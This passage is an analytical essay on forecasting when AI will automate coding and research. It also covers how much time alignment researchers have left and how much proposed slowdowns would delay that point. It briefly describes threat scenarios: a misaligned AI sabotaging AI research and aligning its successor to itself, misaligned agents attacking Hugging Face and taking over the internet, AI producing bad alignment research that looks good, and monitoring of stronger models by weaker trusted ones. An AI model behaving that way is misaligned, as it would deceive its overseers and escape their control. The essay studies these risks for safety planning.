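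Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported earlier dates again. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had adopted a shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo had also lowered the required task length from three years to one.

Assuming that every doubling takes the same time gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. Three-year tasks were then 11.3 doublings away, or 62 months at Kokotajlo's old doubling time of 5.5 months. The new doubling time of four months reduces that to 45 months, and the lower finish line reduces it to 39. The doubling time therefore accounts for 17 of the 23 months and the finish line for six, or nearly nine if the finish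 line is changed first. Lifland's date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update mentions no change to Lifland's finish line.

The faster doubling time came partly from three newly tested models and partly from METR's revised task set and its reanalysis of old results, so only some of it was new information about AI. Kokotajlo changed the threshold that AI progress has to reach based on his judgement that Opus 4.6 was impressive, not on a measurement.

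In August, Lifland and colleagues added two yardsticks, AI companies' revenue and the uplift that AI gives to programmers. All three yardsticks gave similar dates for automated coding, which the group found surprising and somewhat reassuring. The simplest version of the uplift method needs just three numbers. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift at full automation at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months:

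ΔT = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | ΔT |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR experiment | 33 months |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |
| Uplift of 32 at full automation | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |

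The present level matters more here than it did with task length. Subtracting one from uplifts of 1.2 and 2 leaves 0.2 and 1, a fivefold difference. METR thought its experiment had understated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may well have overstated theirs. This disagreement about the present uplift moves the date by 20 months.

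The forecast moved in November almost entirely because of new evidence. Lifland and colleagues kept their existing model and filtered its runs to match METR's findings at Anthropic. The largest single change in December had been to expect less help from AI before it automated coding. If METR is right, AI's help came even earlier than in *AI 2027*. In that case, correcting mistakes in the old model moved the forecast further from what happened. This doesn't show that the old model was right, because its early dates depended partly on those mistakes.

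The group also checks its forecasts by comparing actual progress with its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. The scenario reaches automated coding 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 75%, it would take 31 months and arrive in about November 2027. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, so the choice of average alone moved the date by nearly five months before rounding.

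### The curve that nearly fixed the date

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the models behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters had given 45% weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together fit within 45 months. Titotal objected that this limit depends on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, but not on the present time horizon. The model would still predict superhuman coders within four years if it started with an AI that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks.

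The group's reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepts the mathematics but not how titotal applied it. It argues that doublings get easier because AI is more capable, not because time has passed. An AI with a shorter horizon should therefore start further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, it should take 8.4 months at 15 seconds.

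The table shows the wait for one-year tasks under each approach:

| Starting horizon | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter, starting at 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter, starting further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.9 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 15 seconds | 7.1 years | 3.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 15 milliseconds | 10.8 years | 3.6 years | 19 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 18 years | 3.7 years | 162 years |

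If AI really is weaker, the starting level does matter, as the authors say, and in the last column it matters even more than it does with constant doublings. But titotal's objection still applies to errors in measuring current AI. If METR had overstated every horizon by the same factor, the measured doubling time would still be 4.5 months, so the third column would apply and the forecast would hardly change.

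The result therefore depends mostly on the rate of shrinkage, and there was little evidence for any particular rate. Lifland later tried to estimate it by judging how much harder some doublings were than others, without knowing what the answers would imply for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit is 64 months away at 7% and 15 months away at 30%. Lifland settled on 8% for the new model. METR's measurements since then suggest a rate nearer 4%, which would put the limit more than nine years away.

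The forecast gives two main arguments for expecting doubling times to shrink somewhat. One is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which doublings at a constant rate never reach. The other is close to Todd's, that the skills needed for long tasks carry over to longer ones. If such an AI is possible, the first argument shows that the curve must bend eventually, but not that it bends before AI automates coding, as the forecast requires.

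The data don't settle whether doubling times are shrinking or constant. titotal thought the recent speed-up was more likely a blip or a new, faster exponential than the start of a curve with ever-shorter doublings, and the authors agreed that it was weak evidence for their side. Epoch AI has since tested how well several curves predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. On three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, two separate straight lines predicted best, which is consistent with a one-off change of speed. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the new model put automated coding in 2029 with shrinking doubling times and in 2034 with constant ones. With doubling times constant at the recent pace of about four months, it gave 2030.

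titotal also found a simpler problem, which turned out to be a bug. The old model assumed that AI had sped up research by a factor of 1.1 so far and would speed it up by 8.5 when it became a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code gave 3.06, the geometric mean of the two. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above one, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. When titotal ran the faulty version backwards, it implied that AI had once made research slower than having no AI at all.

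Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later. With further corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the authors themselves, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 in total. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The change reflected no new information about AI, yet it was larger than the one the group made in April 2026 after several months of unexpectedly fast progress.

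### Why the late side is longer

Even a correct model needs an estimate of the rate of progress, and a rate below that estimate lengthens the wait more than a rate equally far above it shortens the wait. Suppose transformative AI is six doublings away, and the field is equally likely to manage one doubling a year or three. At the average rate of two a year, the wait would be three years. But the actual wait is either six years or two, which average to four.

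The extra year arises because the wait is calculated by dividing by the speed. Progress that is slower than average by one doubling a year adds three years to the wait, while progress that is faster by the same amount saves only one. The effect grows quickly as the speed becomes more uncertain. If the two possible speeds were 0.25 and 3.75 doublings a year, the average speed would still be two, but the average wait would be nearly 13 years.

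(This happens only when the forecaster averages speeds. Three doublings a year and one a year are doubling times of 4 and 12 months, which average 8 months. Six doublings at 8 months each take four years, which is the correct average wait.)

An early arrival can still be likely when the average arrival date is late. In the first example, there is an even chance that transformative AI comes in two years, so someone who planned for year four would have a 50% chance of being too late.

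The group's forecasts for automated coding in August 2026 show the same lopsided shape. They assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

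Lifland's median date is two and a half years after the 10% date, and the 90% date is more than 40 years after the median. One reason is that the date can't be earlier than the present, while a slowdown could last for decades.

With a distribution like this, the most likely year comes well before the median. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI as good as top experts peaked in 2028, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. When several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, reported on the new model, they compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's median output, as the AI Futures Project complained. This made the group seem to have changed its mind more than it had. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years.

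### Multiplying probabilities instead

A forecaster can also fix a date and ask how likely transformative AI is to arrive by then. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this for 2043. They meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than a human's cost. They listed ten things that would all have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

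| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
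| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't | 95% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten required steps and gets 0.4%. Only the third step looks very unlikely, and the result is small mainly because there are so many steps. The result is also very sensitive to overall optimism. If each step is half as likely to fail as the paper estimates, the answer rises to 12%, which is 30 times the original figure.

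The multiplication is exact if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded, but this is hard to do in practice. If researchers have found the algorithms and made them learn quickly and run cheaply, then AI turned out to be easier than expected, or the field got much better at it. The later technical steps should then be more likely to succeed than they look today.

If ten independent steps each have a 60% chance of success, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. But the steps might instead share a level of difficulty, with AI equally likely to be easy, giving each step a 90% chance, or hard, giving each a 30% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but all ten now succeed 17% of the time. In that case, a forecaster who multiplies the separate 60% estimates gets an answer almost 30 times too low.

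The list can also leave out routes to transformative AI. AI that speeds up research might design the robots itself, or do enough valuable work to transform the world without them. A war over Taiwan might delay chip production for five years and still leave time for transformative AI before 2043. If the omitted routes had even a 5% combined chance, they would add far more to the estimate than everything on the list.

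Kokotajlo disagreed mainly with the third step. In the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he recalls that Sanders's median for the computing needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which he thought was far too high. Even if cheap AI were certain, the product would be only 2.5%, so that objection alone doesn't make the two methods agree.

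Extrapolating a trend has the opposite weakness, because the forecaster assumes that nothing in the lower half of that list interrupts it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment at 38%. Someone who accepted that figure, and thought that any derailment would last past the date in question, would have to cut an extrapolated 50% chance to 19%. Most derailments would probably delay AI for a few years without stopping it, so the correction should be smaller for distant dates. But a short delay is enough to make a forecast wrong if the date is only a year or two away.

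### How wide the range should be

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord argues that when informed people go on disagreeing, forecasters should adopt a broad distribution over dates. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. But if two forecasters are equally good, each should be closer to the truth about half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

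Many of the experts spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates, so they disagree less than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord converts that forecast into American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Shortening the forecast to "four years", based on its median, would leave out most of what Kokotajlo believed. In Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading forecasts, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

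However, being very uncertain about when AGI will arrive doesn't settle how likely it is in the next few years. titotal declined to offer an alternative model and advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that extreme uncertainty could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to the AI researchers who expect it soon. The first gives a 1% chance within ten years. Someone deciding whether to start law school would probably ignore that, but couldn't sensibly ignore Ord's estimate of a 20% chance within five years.

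The main reply to Ord is that disagreement among experts should count for less once there is evidence that some of them hadn't seen. Much of the spread in older forecasts came from people guessing at rates of progress that nobody had measured. Ord agrees that forecasters respond to evidence. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. A forecaster who began with a broad distribution should narrow it when the evidence rules out part of it, even if others haven't yet done so.

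In the two-speed example, a two-year wait and a six-year wait are equally likely, so any 80% interval has to include both. Lowering the probability of the slower case to 10% would take evidence that is nine times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. The average wait would then fall from four years to 2.4. METR's findings at Anthropic are probably a few times more likely if AI's help with research is compounding than if it isn't. But a one-off improvement in training could have produced much of the jump, so a factor of nine is hard to justify.

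The AI Futures Project's record is also a reason to narrow forecasts slowly, since even its most aggressive forecast in August had implied that METR's result was very unlikely. Narrowing seems most reasonable for the nearest milestones, where few doublings remain and a mistake about the curve has little time to grow. In November the group's authors agreed that a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, but although they used the same model and evidence, their estimates of the chance that AI would automate all white-collar work before 2028 differed by up to 30 percentage points.

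## From time remaining to time for alignment work

Even a forecaster who knew ΔT exactly wouldn't know how long alignment researchers have. They need to finish while a company can still use what they find, and that may be well before the milestone.

### The last useful moment

Suppose the milestone is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Before reaching it, companies will probably have AI that can do their research, and from then on AI systems will design their own successors. Lifland and colleagues, who expect this in 2027, think companies aren't on track to align the first such AI. If it is misaligned, it might sabotage AI research and align the next model to itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe this danger in *How to pace the US frontier*. People who found a better alignment method after that might no longer be able to apply it to the systems that need it.

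The deadline could come even sooner. Mowshowitz reports that in November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a narrower fear, that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. Neither event requires AI to have transformed the economy first.

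Companies also need time to adopt a method and to train a model with it. So the time left for research is:

research time = ΔT − gap between deadline and milestone − training time − adoption time

In a hypothetical example, AI takes over the design of its successors six months before the milestone. Training the last model designed by people takes four months, and the company needs another six to test a new training method and add it to its process. These periods total 16 months. METR's recent trend gives a ΔT of 20 months for one-year tasks, which would leave researchers four months to develop the method.

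A tool for monitoring a finished model has a later deadline, because the company doesn't have to train anything again. If adopting the tool takes two months, only eight months come off ΔT:

| ΔT | Time to develop a training method | Time to develop a monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | none (four months too late) | 4 months |
| 20 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 40 months | 24 months | 32 months |

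Doubling ΔT from 20 to 40 months gives researchers six times as long to work on a new training method. For the same reason, overestimating ΔT by four months is a small error for a forecaster but could leave these researchers with no time.

### One percentage point a year

Whether the time left is enough also depends on how much research alignment needs. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated this as forecasters do for AI, by dividing the remaining distance by the yearly rate of progress. McAleese put the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 50%. This was a rough compromise between the 90% or more that seemed possible without alignment work and the 10% that Toby Ord had given for this century, assuming people make a serious effort. If each year of research lowers the risk by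 one percentage point, removing it would take 50 years.

McAleese named three things that could make progress nonlinear. Researchers might run out of easy problems, which would slow progress. The field might grow, which would speed it up. And the work might become more relevant as researchers learn what kind of AI they will have to align. McAleese guessed that progress would be roughly linear when these were combined, and added that the average rate would be linear even if progress wasn't.

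Knowing the average rate of decline doesn't help much in working out how much risk will remain in 2028, because that depends on the path the risk takes. Any path from 50% to zero in fifty years averages one percentage point a year, including one on which the risk barely falls until the last decade.

Each row below starts with a reduction of one percentage point in the first year, from August 2022:

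| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk in August 2028 | Time until risk falls to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at one point | 44% | 50 years |
| Grows by 10% a year | 42% | 19 years |
| Grows by 25% a year | 39% | 12 years |
| Doubles every year | under 0.1% | 6 years |
| Always 2% of the remaining risk | 44% | 308 years |

As with Hanson's experts, the same first year of progress can imply very different waits, depending on the curve. But for anyone who expects transformative AI by 2028, the one-point figure is more worth questioning than the curve, which hardly matters unless progress has been doubling every year or so.

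That figure is a guess, and no benchmark exists to check it against. McAleese considered it very uncertain and wanted only to be within a factor of ten. That is precise enough to compare AI with asteroid strikes, but not to decide whether 20 months is enough time. The work would take five years at ten points a year and five hundred years at a tenth of a point a year.

### Research that more people can't speed up

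A larger field should make faster progress, but perhaps not on every problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organization, distinguishes parallel research, which many people can divide among themselves, from serial research. In serial research, each step depends on the one before, so the work takes calendar time however many people join.

In Soares's toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and nobody can do them faster. Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, but 4,000 people would also need 25 years.

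If AGI were 26 years away, research that brought it two years closer would leave too little time to solve alignment in this example, even if it completed all 900 years of the parallel work. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that research advancing both alignment and AI capabilities is justified if it helps alignment more. Such research may do work that the field could have done later with more people, while shortening the time left for work that more people can't speed up.

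Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing models can mostly be done in parallel, because many people can make observations at once, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is more serial. In mathematics and physics, a new way of seeing a problem has sometimes come only from a later generation, who grew up with the flawed view and could see past it.

Critics replied that these examples all come from theory, and that engineering can speed up a lot when many people work on it, as it does in wartime. Adding people helps only once somebody knows roughly what to build. But alignment might not need a full theory at first. A collection of practical methods could be enough to align the next few models, which could then help align later ones.

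The number 25 is also invented, and the case for hiring depends on it. If an essential piece of work takes 25 years and transformative AI arrives within the next decade, the work won't be finished in time, even with more staff. If the longest essential piece takes one year, a bigger field could make good use of the time left.

### Waiting for better models to study

Amodei thinks extra time is most useful shortly before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two to study them before that point could greatly reduce the risk.

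On this view, later years of alignment research may be worth more than earlier ones. If better models make each year's work twice as valuable as the previous year's, the work done in the final year before the deadline is worth about as much as all the earlier work combined. Slow progress so far would then not imply that the remaining time is nearly worthless.

However, a pause gives researchers more time with the models that exist when it begins, which are worse than those that would have come later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore argues against pausing too early, when safety work has less effect. Because nobody knows exactly when the critical period will begin, it recommends limits that can be tightened or loosened rather than a complete stop.

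Soares replies that a rush of talented people near the end would put in many years of labour, but within only a few calendar years. If the field has to rethink its basic concepts three times, it is unlikely to do so in five years, however important it has become.

I think these arguments mostly apply to different kinds of work.

 

Tests on current models are well suited to a late surge of effort, because the tests need capable models and many people can run them at once. Conceptual work benefits less from better models and needs to start early.

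### When AI speeds up alignment research

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research itself. Whether this helps depends on how much it speeds up capabilities research at the same time:

alignment progress before the deadline = alignment speed × (remaining distance ÷ capabilities speed)

If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities and alignment research, alignment researchers work twice as fast for half as long and get no more done than they would have without the speedup. If it doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes alignment research only 1.5 times as fast, they get three quarters as much done. In both cases, people have half the calendar time for any thinking they have to do themselves.

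There is some reason to expect the less favourable case. AI has improved fastest on tasks that a program can check, but experts have to judge a lot of safety work, such as the design of AI evaluations. A misaligned AI could also produce bad alignment research that looks good. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that people are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

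AI's help is worth more if there is a long period in which AI can do useful research but cannot yet undermine it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that the most practical ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help with alignment research. These methods work less well when each model is far more capable than the last.

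Companies can also change the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research by moving computing power between them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 4% for other research, including safety. Under the paper's proposal, these shares might become 19% and 11%. With Cotra's square-root formula and the same labour as before, safety research would run 1.7 times as fast and capabilities research about half as fast, so the company would do three times as much safety research for each step in capabilities.

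### Which dates to plan for

Someone choosing a project has to weigh several possible deadlines. People often argue for giving short timelines more weight than their probability alone justifies, because fewer people are preparing for them and they carry a higher risk of AI takeover. Forethought uses "leverage" for the difference a person's work could make in a given scenario, and doubts that it is always highest when time is short.

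One reason is that the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, eight more years at those rates would multiply the community's resources by between two and six. People would also understand the problem better by then.

Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A researcher who could lower the takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly do this. Funders probably couldn't, because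 it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time.

The probabilities still matter. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by one in the 2035 scenario, where the future is worth 40% more. If the scenarios are equally likely, planning for 2027 does about 1.4 times as much good. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, planning for 2035 is better.

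Forethought published this in January 2026, and METR's findings at Anthropic have since made 2027 look more likely. But the end of 2027 is now about a year away, so some projects that would have been worth starting in January could no longer finish in time.

Some campaigners for a pause think people focus too much on dates. They argue that a pause is a good idea whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten, and that a plan that changes with every forecast was probably too fragile to begin with. They have seen people drop promising projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse.

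This is good advice for work that does some good every year, such as public advocacy. It is less helpful for someone developing a training method, which has no effect until a company adopts it. Even the value of a pause depends partly on the date, since a pause that begins after a misaligned AI has taken over research may come too late.

### What each proposed slowdown would add

Governments and companies can also change ΔT. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that society might need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support work on the necessary tools.

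In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As a simple estimate from the exponential formula, the doubling time would then rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, and the wait for one-year tasks from 20 months to 41.

Most proposals from late 2026 would add much less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model until at least January.

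Lifland estimated the effect of all three measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how far the waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The longest delay in the table comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China agree to slow down. Axios' *First look* describes the slowdown as verified, with companies in several countries developing AI openly instead of racing in secret.

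| Proposal | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automated AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automated AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
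| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |
| *Plan A* | Superintelligence | 10 years (2030 to 2040) | AI Futures Project |

These estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other estimates come from people at the project. The last row is a recommendation that includes a date, not a forecast of what the policy would do.

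The pretraining delay adds so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, although Lifland thinks its effect is slightly larger than the model estimates. Research also continues during the waiting periods, which limits the time they add. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplied 14 days by six generations of models to get 84 days, generously assuming that no progress happens while a company waits. Gould and Bostock get less than half of that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

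None of the waiting periods adds close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. If delay grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a waiting period of about six months. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had suggested a waiting period of nine months. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap on computing with a waiting period if politics allows, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period has more of its effect later.

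The timing also matters for alignment researchers. In the earlier example, they had four months to develop a new training method. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would give them about six, because it delays automated research by two months. The rest of its effect comes after AI is already doing the research. The cap on computing would give them about 16 months, although Larsen and Dean think a year's delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent a takeover.

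Progress might also catch up after a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can quickly return to where they would have been. Suppose that after a 12-month pause, progress runs at twice its normal speed until it has caught up. A milestone that was six months away when the pause began arrives nine months late, while one that was 24 months away arrives on time.

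Researchers and AI developers disagree about how long the United States could slow down by itself. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is less worried about losing the lead, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

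Even a slowdown that every country accepted would have a downside, because other dangers would continue in the meantime. By McAleese's reasoning, another year is worth having if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it raises other existential risks. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, compared with McAleese's figure of a one-point reduction from alignment research. Engineered pandemics and wars between great powers could add much more, and Forethought thinks the risk of both may be unusually high in the years just before superintelligence.
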